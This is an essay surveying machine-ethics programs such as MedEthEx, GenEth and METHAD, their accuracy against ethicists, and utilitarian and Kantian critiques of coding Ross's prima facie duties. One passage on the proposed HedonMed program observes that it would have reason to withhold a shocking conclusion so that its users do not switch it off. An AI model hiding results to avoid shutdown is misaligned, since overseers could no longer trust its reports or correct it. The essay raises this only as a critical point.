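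For the question about mild speeding, the six-case principle can give either answer, depending on a judgment somebody makes before running the program. If the person entering the case decides that driving slightly too fast violates the duty to keep to the speed limit (-1) and taking control satisfies it (+1), taking control meets the principle's fourth clause, and the car takes over. If the person thinks a few miles an hour over the limit is too little to count, both values are 0. Leaving the driver in control then meets the last clause, and the car does nothing.

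The Andersons think that rewording the questions to describe the ethical features more pointedly would improve the results. It probably would, since some ethicists may have disagreed because they pictured a case differently. But it would also make the test easier, because ethicists would have little moral assessment left to do if the question stated that a patient's refusal is not fully autonomous and that he will suffer considerable harm.

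GenEth's principle has to fit its training cases, so the questions drawn from those cases measured how far the ethicists agreed with the people who had trained the program. Only the 11 or so new questions tested whether the principle gave acceptable answers in cases it had not learned from.

### METHAD's network of causes

METHAD, short for Medical Ethics Advisor, came from the Technical University of Munich in 2022. Meier, Hein and colleagues explain on the project's website, *METHAD*, that it advises on whether to start, continue or stop a medical treatment. Its cases include those of children, patients who can no longer decide for themselves, and patients who demand treatment that will not help them.

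Like MedEthEx, METHAD uses all of Beauchamp and Childress's principles except justice. The team left justice out because countries and philosophers disagree about how to distribute medical care, and it did not want to build one health system's approach into the program.

METHAD asks the user for up to twenty pieces of information, mostly in numerical form. They cover:

- the patient's present health and quality of life
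- how much the treatment would probably change the length and quality of the patient's life, for better or worse, and how likely each effect is
- how much risk the patient is willing to take, and whether the patient would rather have a longer life or a better one
- the patient's age and capacity to decide
- any advance directive (written instructions from when the patient was still competent), and how well it fits the present situation
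- how well a relative or other representative knows the patient's wishes

These values enter a fuzzy cognitive map, a network in which weighted links connect causes to their effects. A node for the patient's capacity to decide, for instance, has a positive link to the node for autonomy. At each step, every node adds up the values of the nodes that feed into it, multiplied by the weights of the links, and an S-shaped curve converts the sum to a number between 0 and 1:

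New value of a node = f(Σ weight × value of each node that feeds into it)

The network repeats this step until its values settle. The last node's value is then the recommendation, from 0 (strongly against the treatment) to 1 (strongly in favour). The team counts 0.5 or more as approval.

In an invented example, a competent patient refuses a treatment that would do a great deal of good at little risk. Three nodes feed into the recommendation: beneficence at 0.9, non-maleficence at 0.8 and the patient's refusal at 1. With weights of 2, 1 and -2, the sum is 1.8 + 0.8 - 2 = 0.6. A common S-shaped curve, 1 / (1 + e⁻ˣ), turns this into 0.65, so the program would recommend treating the patient against his will. If the refusal has a weight of -5 instead, the sum is -2.4 and the recommendation falls to 0.08.

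METHAD made this mistake early in its training. When competent patients refused highly beneficial treatment, its recommendations were 0.3 to 0.6 higher than the ethicists' answers. In most training cases the patient wanted the beneficial treatment, so the program had few examples in which autonomy had to outweigh everything else. The team added more cases of this kind. In the example on the website, the recommendation still rises at first because of the medical benefit, then falls as the network factors in the patient's capacity to decide.

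MedEthEx could not make this mistake if its user had entered the refusal as fully autonomous, because its first clause accepts every such refusal. METHAD's weights could express much finer differences than MedEthEx's clauses, but the team had to adjust the training cases to get a result that one line of MedEthEx could express.

### METHAD's agreement with ethicists

The training data consisted of 69 cases from published collections, most of which had come before clinical ethics committees. The collections often included a suggested answer. Where they did not, the team's ethicists decided what a committee would most likely have recommended. The team also made variants of the cases by changing one value at a time, so that the program could learn which factors mattered.

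The team used a genetic algorithm to find the weights. It starts with random sets of weights, keeps those that come closest to the ethicists' answers, combines them and makes occasional random changes. The team trained the program on two thirds of the cases and tested it on the rest. They did this three times, dividing the cases differently each time.

| | Training cases | Test cases |
|---|---|---|
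| Same recommendation as the ethicists | 92% | 75% |
| Average distance from the ethicists' answer, on a scale from 0 to 1 | 0.11 | 0.23 |

This was a harder test than the one for MedEthEx, since the cases were more varied and the program had to agree with ethicists on cases it had never seen. Its result is also easier to interpret than GenEth's 88%, which combined old and new questions. But each test set contained only about 23 cases, so 75% means about 17 right answers. Even across all 69 cases, chance could easily move the result by ten percentage points either way.

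Hein, Meier and colleagues (2022), in *A Fuzzy-Cognitive-Maps Approach to Decision-Making in Medical Ethics*, say that the model approximates their ethicists' answers "fairly well". They suggest using it for informal guidance and teaching. The project's authors have given several reasons for keeping it out of clinics:

- Meier (2026), in *Large Language Models versus Fuzzy Cognitive Maps for Solving Moral Dilemmas*, writes that clinical use would require much higher agreement than 75%.
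- Meier and colleagues say that refining the program would take hundreds of new training cases.
- The team warns that a program can miss a factor its designers left out, and that selecting or coding the cases badly could make its advice discriminatory.
- Meier and Hein (2023), in *Building an Algorithmic Advisory System for Moral Decision Making*, report great resistance to putting patients' fate in the hands of machines. In the foreseeable future they expect such systems to support human judgment.

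More data might solve the first two problems. The last would remain even if METHAD always agreed with ethicists, because patients may want a person to make such a decision and take responsibility for it.

### Replies to METHAD

METHAD prompted more than twenty published comments. Coin and Dubljević (2022), in *Using Algorithms to Make Ethical Judgements*, object that many of its inputs are subjective, so different users will get different advice about the same patient. The team's test could not have detected this, because the researchers had already entered the values for every case. The Andersons' tests had the same gap, but METHAD takes up to twenty values, whereas MedEthEx needed three.

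Coin and Dubljević also think METHAD is biased towards intervention, partly because its scale has no neutral middle and a recommendation of exactly 0.5 counts as approval. That rule alone can hardly matter much, since few recommendations will be exactly 0.5. A more serious problem is that nearly identical scores of 0.49 and 0.51 lead to opposite advice. A program that reported everything from 0.4 to 0.6 as undecided would avoid this.

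Their other argument for a bias is stronger. Beneficence and non-maleficence both concern the results of treatment, so METHAD in effect counts consequences twice, and it leaves out fairness. The early trouble with refusals by competent patients is consistent with this bias, although the team attributed it to a shortage of suitable training cases. Coin and Dubljević favour a model that scores the person acting, the deed and its consequences separately from -2 to +2, and allows a 0 when information is missing. At first, they would let machines act only when all three scores have the same sign.

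Demaree-Cotton, Earp and Savulescu (2022), in *How to use AI ethically for ethical decision-making*, ask whether such a program could be better than an ethics committee. They compare it with lung cancer detection software, which can outperform radiologists because its training includes early scans in which radiologists missed cancers that later tests found. No later test shows that an ethics committee was wrong, so a program that learns only from committees' verdicts can at best imitate them. It would still be useful when there is no time to convene a committee.

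Training a program on many committees would not correct a mistake that most of them share, though Demaree-Cotton and colleagues accept that it might average out the mistakes of each. They also point out that textbook cases tend to have fairly obvious answers. The trade-offs that are right for an adult who needs emergency surgery may not be right for a child facing three months of painful intensive care with a tiny chance of an acceptable life. A program trained on the first kind of case may go wrong on the second, and nobody could easily tell, because ethicists disagree about the answer.

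They are more hopeful about transparency. People often have strong moral intuitions without knowing what caused them. If METHAD shows how heavily it weighted autonomy, a committee that rejects its advice can say that beneficence deserved more weight in this case and give the patient a clearer reason, so METHAD could help even when its advice is wrong. One can check a fuzzy cognitive map like this because people assigned each node a meaning, although METHAD's 54 links are harder to take in than the Andersons' four or five clauses.

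Most of this debate has relied on argument. The systematic review *Should Artificial Intelligence be used to support clinical ethical decision-making?* analysed 44 publications, most of which referred to METHAD or to the Patient Preference Predictor, a proposed tool for estimating what incapacitated patients would want. Only one of the articles drew on empirical research.

### Learning the weights of reasons

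At the 2024 AIES conference on AI, ethics and society, Alcaraz, Knoks and Streit of the University of Luxembourg proposed another way to learn from decided cases. Their paper, *Estimating Weights of Reasons Using Metaheuristics*, starts from the view that an act is right or wrong because of the balance of reasons for and against it. Their model also includes facts that change the weight of a reason. An amplifier increases it, an attenuator reduces it and an undercutter cancels it.

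In their example, you have promised your mother to eat a piece of cake, and your hungry niece is sitting next to you. Your niece stole a toy earlier today but regrets it, and your mother has just released you from your promise.

| Reason | Starting weight | Final weight |
|---|---|---|
| You promised to eat the cake | 2 for eating it | 0, because your mother released you |
| You would enjoy it | 2 for eating it | 2 |
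| Your niece is hungry | 3 for giving it to her | 3 |
| She would enjoy it | 2 for giving it to her | 2 |
| She stole a toy | 3 against giving it to her | 1, because her regret takes away 2 |

Eating the cake scores 2 and giving it away scores 3 + 2 - 1 = 4, so you should give it to her. If your mother had not released you, both options would score 4 and be permissible. If, in addition, your niece had no regrets, eating the cake would win by 4 to 2.

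The program receives the structure of each case and the right answer, and a genetic algorithm searches for weights that reproduce the answers. Alcaraz and colleagues tested this on random artificial cases with five options each, using 200 cases for training and 300 for testing. With 50 considerations, the program answered about 90% of the test cases correctly. With 100, it answered more than 80% correctly. Accuracy also stayed above 90% when each training case had a 40% chance that its answer would be replaced by a random one.

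Giving every consideration the same weight produced 62% to 73% accuracy, depending on the formula for combining them. Much of the accuracy therefore came from knowing which facts count for or against an option. Alcaraz and colleagues credit the learned weights with 30 to 40 percentage points, but the gain in their own figures is only about 22 to 28 points.

The researchers generated the answers by adding up hidden weights, rather than collecting them from ethicists. The experiments therefore show that the algorithm can recover weights when verdicts come from weighing reasons, but not that ethicists reach their verdicts that way. The training answers also contained random errors, which are a milder test than a mistake that many ethicists share.

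Alcaraz and colleagues' program can fit weights to a set of verdicts even if some of them conflict, a practical advantage over GenEth, which cannot learn from contradictory cases until somebody resolves the contradiction. GenEth, however, produces a principle that people can read as a set of conditions. It also requires information about how far an action satisfies each duty, while Alcaraz and colleagues' program requires only whether a reason is present. Users of their program therefore don't have to grade each harm, but they must treat a mild harm and a severe one as separate reasons and decide which applies.

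### METHAD and ChatGPT

In his 2026 article, Meier compares METHAD with chatbots and repeats the original study's figure of 75% for METHAD's accuracy. He discusses how the systems work and where they go wrong, but does not measure their performance in a new test. He considers such a test difficult because METHAD takes numbers and returns a number, while a chatbot takes a description and returns an argument.

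Meier's main example comes from an experiment that other researchers published in 2023. They asked ChatGPT about a woman in labour who refuses a caesarean section although a complication endangers her and the baby. ChatGPT discussed all four of Beauchamp and Childress's principles and handled beneficence and justice well. But its answer implied that overriding the woman's refusal would be ethically the same whether the danger was to her alone or also to the baby. Meier considers this a grave mistake, because a competent patient may refuse treatment at her own risk, and he thinks only the danger to the baby makes the case a dilemma.

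METHAD had also struggled most with cases where competent patients refused treatment. But the two systems went wrong for different reasons, and a single answer from 2023 is little evidence about later chatbots. Meier cautions that one model's faults need not recur in its successors.

Meier sees complementary strengths in METHAD and chatbots. METHAD gives a definite recommendation, and people can inspect its weights, but it cannot explain its recommendation in words. Chatbots can explain theirs, but the reasons they give may not be what produced the answer, and their developers often restrict them from taking a side. Meier thinks an ideal adviser would give both a precise judgment and a justification for it, and that real decisions are best left to humans for now.

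Researchers should be able to compare a chatbot with METHAD despite their different formats. They could describe each case to the chatbot in words, require a number from 0 to 1 and compare it with the ethicists' answer, as the Munich team did for METHAD. METHAD's own 69 cases would be a poor choice because they come from published books, and the chatbot's training data may include both the cases and the answers. New cases would be fairer, especially if nurses or doctors who did not know the ethicists' verdicts entered the values for METHAD. The test would then also measure how much accuracy METHAD loses when users supply the estimates.

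## Utilitarian and Kantian objections to programming Ross's duties

A program that always agreed with ethicists could still rest on a mistaken moral theory. In *Do Machines Have Prima Facie Duties?*, Lucas and Comstock (2015) argue on utilitarian grounds that a machine should eventually have one duty instead of several. Hooker and Kim, working in the tradition of Immanuel Kant, would replace ethicists' intuitions with tests of whether an agent's reasons are coherent.

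### The argument from needed exceptions

The Andersons begin their case for several duties with the failures of theories that have only one. Judging acts only by their results can justify sacrificing one person's rights for other people's benefit, and it leaves out what people deserve. Following a rule regardless of results also causes problems, as in the Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy's example of a would-be murderer who asks where your friend is. Kant held that lying is always wrong, but Ross thought you may lie to save your friend.

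The Andersons conclude that any single principle needs exceptions. A list of prima facie duties allows for them, because each duty can be overridden by a stronger one. The list can also vary between fields such as medicine, law and journalism.

In an interview published by Anderson and colleagues in 2021, Susan Leigh Anderson makes the same objection to ranking duties in a fixed order, as Asimov's laws do, because the top duty would be absolute. Michael Anderson gives the example of a robot's duty to maintain itself, which should come first when nothing else is pressing but not when the robot's user is in serious danger.

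Promises are the best-known test of whether such exceptions are real. In *What Makes Right Acts Right?*, a chapter of *The Right and the Good*, Ross (1930) considers how a utilitarian might explain why you should keep a promise that would bring A 1,000 units of good when breaking it would bring B 1,001. The utilitarian can say that keeping promises strengthens trust and breaking them weakens it. If these effects are worth +20 and -30, keeping the promise produces 1,020 units and breaking it produces 971.

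Ross replies that one can always raise B's benefit until it makes up the difference. If B gains 1,051 units, breaking the promise produces 1,021, one more than keeping it, so the utilitarian must break it. Ross doubts that anyone thinks about promises this way. He also imagines two men dying alone together. Breaking a promise between them could not affect anyone else's trust, but he thinks the promise would still bind.

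Other exceptions favour the utilitarian. The Stanford Encyclopedia describes a case from W. A. Pickard-Cambridge, who criticised Ross in 1932. Anne promises a poor man $100 in six months' time, and he wins the lottery before she pays. Most people would say she no longer has to pay. A utilitarian can explain this easily, since the money would now do him little good. Ross's theory seems to require payment, so he had to argue that Anne had really promised to pay a *poor* man.

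### Does the argument beg the question?

Lucas and Comstock object to the word "needed". People do make exceptions in everyday moral judgment, but a moral theory has to settle whether those exceptions are justified. The Andersons instead treat them as facts that a theory must fit. A utilitarian who thinks Ross is wrong about the promise has no reason to count that example against utilitarianism.

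This is a fair point, since the argument from exceptions can persuade only people who share its intuitions. But Lucas and Comstock also say that a moral theory has to start from considered judgments, and they recommend their own theory partly because it gives the intuitively correct verdict about a care robot. Their real disagreement with the Andersons is about how long intuitions should be trusted. Lucas and Comstock expect that better information will eventually overturn some of them, whereas the Andersons' programs revise a principle whenever it departs from what ethicists think.

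### One duty for people and machines

The argument of Lucas and Comstock has two premises and a conclusion:

1. People have one overriding duty, which is to satisfice expected welfare.
2. Machines have the same duties as people.
3. Machines therefore have that one duty.

To satisfice is to choose something good enough, even if it isn't the best. Lucas and Comstock combine satisficing with hedonistic act utilitarianism, so welfare means happiness.

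They defend the premise about machines by asking what extra duty a machine could have. The only one they find plausible is a duty always to defer to human judgment, and they reject it because people are prejudiced. But a machine would still have reason to defer if human judgment, though biased, were more reliable than its own. A machine might also have fewer duties than a person, since it is hard to see what gratitude or self-improvement would require of a medication reminder.

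A care robot may also owe more to its own patient than to strangers. Lucas and Comstock say that patients will trust such machines only if the machines' decisions always put the individual patient's welfare first, but their own theory does not do this. In one of their examples, Paul needs medication for a small, tolerable pain, while Peter, nearby, will die without it. They say a doctor who followed their theory would not hesitate to give it to Peter. Giving it to Peter is surely right, but it would not reassure Paul that his robot put him first.

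The premise about people faces three objections:

- **Numbers.** John arrives fifteen minutes late for George's wedding and offers him $15. George is offended, because John has not understood what friendship is. Lucas and Comstock reply that the Andersons also have to turn moral values into numbers. They add that patients manage to rate their pain from 1 to 10 when a doctor asks, although the question feels unnatural.
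- **Consequentialism.** They assume, without a full defence, that results determine what is right. They set aside virtue ethics and some feminist theories because these deny that one can put numbers on moral goods. But that a theory is hard to program does not make it false.
- **Rights and duties.** Here they rely on the British philosopher R. M. Hare, who distinguished two levels of moral thinking. With full information and enough time, people should work out which act has the best results. In everyday life they should follow rules such as "keep your promises", because these rules have developed to produce good results.

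On Hare's view, a utilitarian can keep most of Ross's list in practice, treating the duties as rules of thumb that can change when circumstances do.

### How good is good enough?

According to Lucas and Comstock, a decision is adequate if it makes some people happier overall without making anyone unhappy. Jeremy recommends killing one person to save five, but this standard would protect the victim because the killing makes that person worse off.

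But the definition does not specify what to compare a decision with. Giving the medication to either Peter or Paul is adequate compared with giving it to nobody, since one man gains and the other is no worse off. Neither choice is adequate compared with the other, because each leaves one man worse off than the alternative would. Choosing Peter requires a further step, such as noticing that his gain is much larger. That step is maximising, and Lucas and Comstock end their article by giving machines the duty to produce the greatest good.

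Satisficing also fits poorly with Ross's view that you have a duty to keep your promise to A. If 1,000 units for A and 1,001 units for B are both good enough, the theory permits you to keep the promise or break it.

### Edith's medication

The main example in Lucas and Comstock's article is Edith, an elderly patient who has not taken her medication. EthEl can remind her or wait. Lucas and Comstock score reminding at three times and compare the totals, but they give values for waiting only at the start. The later values for waiting in this table follow the Andersons' own coding, in which autonomy stays at +2 and the non-maleficence and beneficence values are the reverse of those for reminding. Values are listed in the order non-maleficence, beneficence, autonomy.

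| Time | Remind | Wait | Higher total | MedEthEx's clauses |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 0, 0, -1 (total -1) | 0, 0, +2 (total 2) | Wait | Wait |
| 4 | +1, +1, -1 (total 1) | -1, -1, +2 (total 0) | Remind | Wait |
| 6 | +2, +2, -1 (total 3) | -2, -2, +2 (total -2) | Remind | Wait |

EthEl does not decide by adding up the values. With these numbers, the autonomy differential for waiting is always 3, so under MedEthEx's first clause, EthEl would wait indefinitely.

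Lucas and Comstock propose a future program called HedonMed, which would count Edith's sense of control as part of her happiness. Its principle is that a machine respects autonomy sufficiently whenever it satisfices welfare. They say EthEl would never override a fully autonomous decision, while HedonMed would on rare occasions. They overstate the point when they call prima facie duties absolute, since Ross and the Andersons say the opposite. But their description fits MedEthEx's first clause, which accepts every fully autonomous refusal.

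HedonMed would need estimates of how likely a reminder is to work and how much the pill and the interruption would affect Edith's welfare. Suppose a reminder has a 50% chance of getting her to take a pill that would raise her welfare by 6 units, and the interruption lowers it by 1 unit. Reminding her then has an expected gain of 0.5 × 6 - 1 = 2 units. If Edith hates being nagged and the interruption lowers her welfare by 4 units, the expected gain is 0.5 × 6 - 4 = -1, and HedonMed should leave her alone.

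This is better than EthEl's method in one respect, because HedonMed would use how much Edith herself minds instead of giving every patient a fixed -1. Someone could ask her, but her answer would have to be on the same scale as the medical harm, and HedonMed would also need an estimate of the chance that a reminder works. Lucas and Comstock want it to count the effects on everyone else as well, including the public's likely reaction to its decisions. They admit that their theory demands a great deal of data, and it needs more estimates than Ross's even though it has fewer duties.

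Satisficing could reduce the work if the program stopped at the first adequate option, but HedonMed would find every adequate option before choosing one. Lucas and Comstock also count the effort of gathering information, which could justify stopping early. The program would then have to estimate the value of further information.

When HedonMed lacked time or information, it would fall back on everyday rules. Lucas and Comstock illustrate this with a hospice patient deciding whether to take morphine. One relative fears the drug will dull his mind and weaken his character, while others say it relieves fear as well as pain and that addiction no longer matters. Until someone can weigh all this, the patient may reasonably follow a rule such as "take the medicine the doctor prescribes".

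Lucas and Comstock acknowledge that HedonMed would therefore behave much like EthEl at first, but they expect the two to diverge later. However, if HedonMed reached a conclusion so shocking that its users would switch it off, it would have a decisive reason not to report it. Its users could not then tell whether its advice was what the theory supported or only what they would accept.

### Can intuitions justify a principle?

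Hooker and Kim share the Andersons' view that machine ethics needs principles and must protect people from being sacrificed for the general good. They object to basing those principles on intuitions, arguing that an intuition is not an argument and that irrelevant details of a situation can change people's intuitions. They add that professional ethicists do no better than anyone else, though they concede in a footnote that the survey they cite is about whether ethicists live up to their beliefs. The survey is therefore only indirect evidence about ethicists' intuitions.

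They also point out that people want driverless cars because human drivers make mistakes, and infer that machines should avoid human moral intuition too. The comparison is weak because tired and distracted drivers cause accidents without having mistaken moral views.

In *Grounding Value Alignment with Ethical Principles*, Kim, Donaldson and Hooker (2019) develop the argument using the "naturalistic fallacy", by which they mean drawing a conclusion about what ought to be solely from facts about what is. An act is not right just because ethicists believe it is. They think the Andersons' method is one of the better attempts to avoid the fallacy, and they consider two interpretations of the method.

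On one interpretation, ethicists' intuitions are a reliable guide to valid principles. But checking this would require already knowing some valid principles, and one might as well program those directly. On the other interpretation, the Andersons accept Ross's view that people can recognise moral truths by reflection, much as they recognise logical truths. Kim and colleagues find moral properties of this kind mysterious and see no way to apply the theory when thoughtful experts disagree.

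The Andersons could reject both interpretations. They describe their method as reflective equilibrium, in which ethicists revise principles and judgments about cases in light of each other. An ethicist who sees that two of her verdicts conflict has a reason to change one, even without an independent test of which is right. But because the method is meant to produce a principle that agrees with intuition, it will not expose a mistake that everyone makes consistently.

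### How many shareholders can outweigh one manager?

Hooker and Kim also object that the Andersons' method has no adequate account of autonomy. They imagine a company that gives false evidence and sends an innocent manager to prison to calm the media and raise its share price. If 10,000 shareholders each gain one unit of benefit, violating the manager's autonomy must score -10,001 to prevent this. With one shareholder, -2 would be enough. Hooker and Kim see no reason why the value of her autonomy should depend on how many people would profit from violating it.

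This is a good objection to a program that adds up benefits without limit, but it does not work against MedEthEx's clauses. Suppose framing the manager scores -2 for autonomy and refusing to frame her scores +2. Refusing then has an autonomy differential of 4, which meets the first clause however many shareholders there are. Framing her meets none of the clauses because its autonomy differential is -4.

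However, the clauses protect the manager only by ignoring the number of people affected. The principle would forbid the false evidence even if it would save 10,000 lives. Some Kantians would accept that, but Ross would have wanted to consider the case.

### Testing the reasons for an action

Hooker and Kim start from the idea that an action, unlike a reflex, has reasons. They call the combination of reasons and action an action plan. A shoplifter's plan might be:

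I want a watch ∧ I can get away with stealing one ⇒ I will steal it

Here ∧ means "and", and ⇒ means that the agent believes the reasons justify the action. A plan must state the agent's reasons as generally as she actually holds them. Suppose an ambulance driver uses his siren because he is late for a meeting with his boss. If he would also use it when late to collect his children, his real reason is that he wants to be on time for something important. This requirement prevents people from making a plan look harmless by describing it very narrowly.

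Their generalisation principle says that if certain reasons justify an action for one person, they justify it for everyone. An agent must therefore be able to believe, without being irrational, that her plan would still work if everyone with the same reasons acted on it. Hooker and Kim express this in quantified modal logic, which can make statements about every agent and about what is possible:

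◇P(C(a) ∧ A(a) ∧ ∀x(C(x) ⇒ A(x)))

C(a) stands for agent a's reasons and A(a) for her action. The part with ∀x means that every agent x with those reasons adopts the same plan. P means "it is physically possible that", and ◇ means "agent a can rationally believe that". The shoplifter fails the test because if everyone stole when they could, shops would lock up their watches and she could no longer get away with it.

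The autonomy principle forbids an agent to interfere with other people's ethical action plans without their informed consent. In the simpler version that Kim and colleagues give for two agents, the plans are compatible if

◇P(A₁ ∧ A₂) ∨ ¬□P(C₁ ∧ C₂)

The sign ∨ means "or", ¬ means "not", and □ means "rationality requires the agent to believe that". So either the agent can rationally believe that both actions could happen, or she doesn't have to believe that both sets of reasons could apply at once.

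Suppose you plan to cross the road if no cars are coming. You step out without noticing a car, and I pull you back. I have used force, but I have not interfered with your plan, since you never planned to cross in front of a car.

Hooker and Kim add a utilitarian principle. Among the actions that pass the other tests, an agent must choose one that she can rationally believe produces the most expected utility. Because the principle applies only to those actions, it cannot justify framing the manager.

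### Reporting a refused medication

Hooker and Kim apply their principles to the Andersons' case of a patient who refuses a drug that would make him slightly more comfortable. The Andersons say the machine should not notify the overseer. Hooker and Kim deny that notifying the overseer would violate the patient's autonomy. He may prefer the overseer not to know, but a preference is not an action plan, and notifying the overseer does not stop him from doing anything. They assume that notifying produces more utility, so on their principles the machine should notify.

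They then change the case so that a report leads to the loss of some privileges. Their proposed rule for the machine is:

Patient consented to reports ∧ ¬Patient took the medication ⇒ Notify

A patient who knows this rule might have either of two plans:

- Use the privileges if he has taken the medication.
- Use the privileges if he has not taken the medication and never consented to reports.

Neither plan conflicts with the rule. The rule could conflict with the plan to take the medication only if the patient both had and had not taken it, and with the other plan only if he both had and had not consented. If the machine reported every missed dose without asking for consent, it would interfere with the plan of a patient who had never agreed.

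This method replaces the duty value for autonomy with questions about consent and plans, which is an improvement when those questions have clear answers. But Hooker and Kim say that the patient must understand what he is agreeing to and have realistic alternatives, so staff must decide how much understanding is enough and whether a frail man who needs a place in the home is really free to refuse its terms. MedEthEx's users make much the same judgment when they decide whether a refusal is fully autonomous.

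The verdict in the original case also depends on an estimate of effects. If the patient would hate being reported more than he would enjoy the extra comfort, notifying no longer produces more utility and the machine should not do it. Hooker and Kim claim to need human judgment only for matters of fact, but comparing the patient's resentment with his comfort requires the kind of estimate that Jeremy needed.

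Kim and colleagues' autonomy principle can also be too insensitive to probability. They describe a pedestrian who runs in front of a car while another vehicle follows closely. Braking might cause a crash, and not braking will certainly kill or seriously injure the pedestrian. They conclude that the driver must brake because a crash is not certain, so braking is compatible with the plans of the person behind, even if a safe stop is unlikely. The same reasoning would apply if a crash were 99% likely and the vehicle behind were a full minibus. The driver would not compare expected harms, because only braking would pass the autonomy test.

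### Is a learned principle still Ross's theory?

Ross would have objected to the Andersons' programs for a different reason. He thought that no rule determines how conflicting duties combine, and that even perfect foresight of an act's effects would not provide one.

Ross used a triangle to explain the difference between prima facie and actual rightness. If two sides of a triangle are equal, two of its angles are equal, whatever else is true of it. Similarly, keeping a promise always counts in favour of an act. But whether the act is actually right depends on its whole nature, so no general description can guarantee that it is right. Under MedEthEx's clauses, however, reaching the minimums does guarantee that an action is preferable, whatever else is true of the case.

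A defender of the programs could reply that ethicists consider the whole case when they choose the duty values. According to the Stanford Encyclopedia, Ross described the right act as the one with the greatest balance of prima facie rightness over prima facie wrongness, so he thought there was something to weigh. He also wanted theorists to compare the convictions of thoughtful people and remove contradictions. GenEth helps ethicists do that, and it can add duties to Ross's list, which he never claimed was complete.

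The programs therefore keep Ross's list and much of his evidence, but they use a different decision procedure. Ross would have little reason to object to treating a learned principle as a summary of judgments that ethicists have already made about a narrow range of cases. The conflict arises when a program applies that summary to a new patient without anyone studying that patient's case. If Ross is right, the program will eventually be applied to a patient whose situation differs in a way that its duty values do not record.

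### The Andersons' replies

The Andersons have answered some of these objections in general terms. They respond to the charge that intuitions are unreliable by saying that ethics has experts, like any other academic subject. Michael Anderson says that ordinary moral judgments are full of partiality and inconsistency, and that people who have spent their careers on ethics probably have greater insight. It is plausible that they are better at noticing relevant facts and contradictions. But this does not answer the objection of Kim and colleagues, because nobody can independently check whether ethicists' final verdicts are more often correct.

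Limiting machines to matters on which ethicists agree keeps one trainer's unusual opinions out of a principle, but does not remove a prejudice that ethicists share. Hooker and Kim object that a machine may have to choose even when ethicists disagree, because doing nothing is also a choice. Michael Anderson answers that a machine can pick either action if time runs out while the duties are nearly tied. He recalls the computer scientist Marvin Minsky saying that "ethics is what you do when you run out of time." This answer works for a near-tie, but is less convincing when half of the ethicists think an action is clearly right and the other half think it is clearly wrong.

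The Andersons used to say that machines should not make life-and-death decisions on their own, because such decisions are controversial. But by 2021 Susan Leigh Anderson thought that the public could vote on what driverless cars should do in possible fatal accidents, and that manufacturers could adopt the majority's view. She reasoned that people might then accept the cars, which would cause fewer deaths than human drivers.

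She considers this consistent with leaving life-and-death decisions to humans, because humans give the cars their rules. But humans give every programmed machine its rules, so this reasoning would remove the old limit almost entirely. Her argument for the vote rests on the lives it would save, not on the voters' moral insight, so Lucas and Comstock could accept it without changing their theory.

Revising a principle when cases conflict deals with the inconsistency that Hooker and Kim object to, if somebody notices it. It also partly satisfies utilitarians, since new information can change the verdicts, but the ethicists still decide which verdict to give up.

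MedEthEx can cite a clause and a training case for its decision, and a critic can dispute either, which helps answer the complaint that an intuition is not an argument. Michael Anderson makes a similar point against utilitarians. He allows that net good may be the only thing that matters morally, but says a machine may need a longer list of features to make its reasoning clear. This is a good practical reason to program several duties, but it leaves open whether utilitarianism is true.

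None of these replies deals with the objection about autonomy. The Andersons set conditions for when a patient's decision is autonomous, but they give no similar test for which actions violate autonomy, or how seriously. Their autonomy scores for reminders and reports also changed between EthEl and the robot they later built with Berenz.
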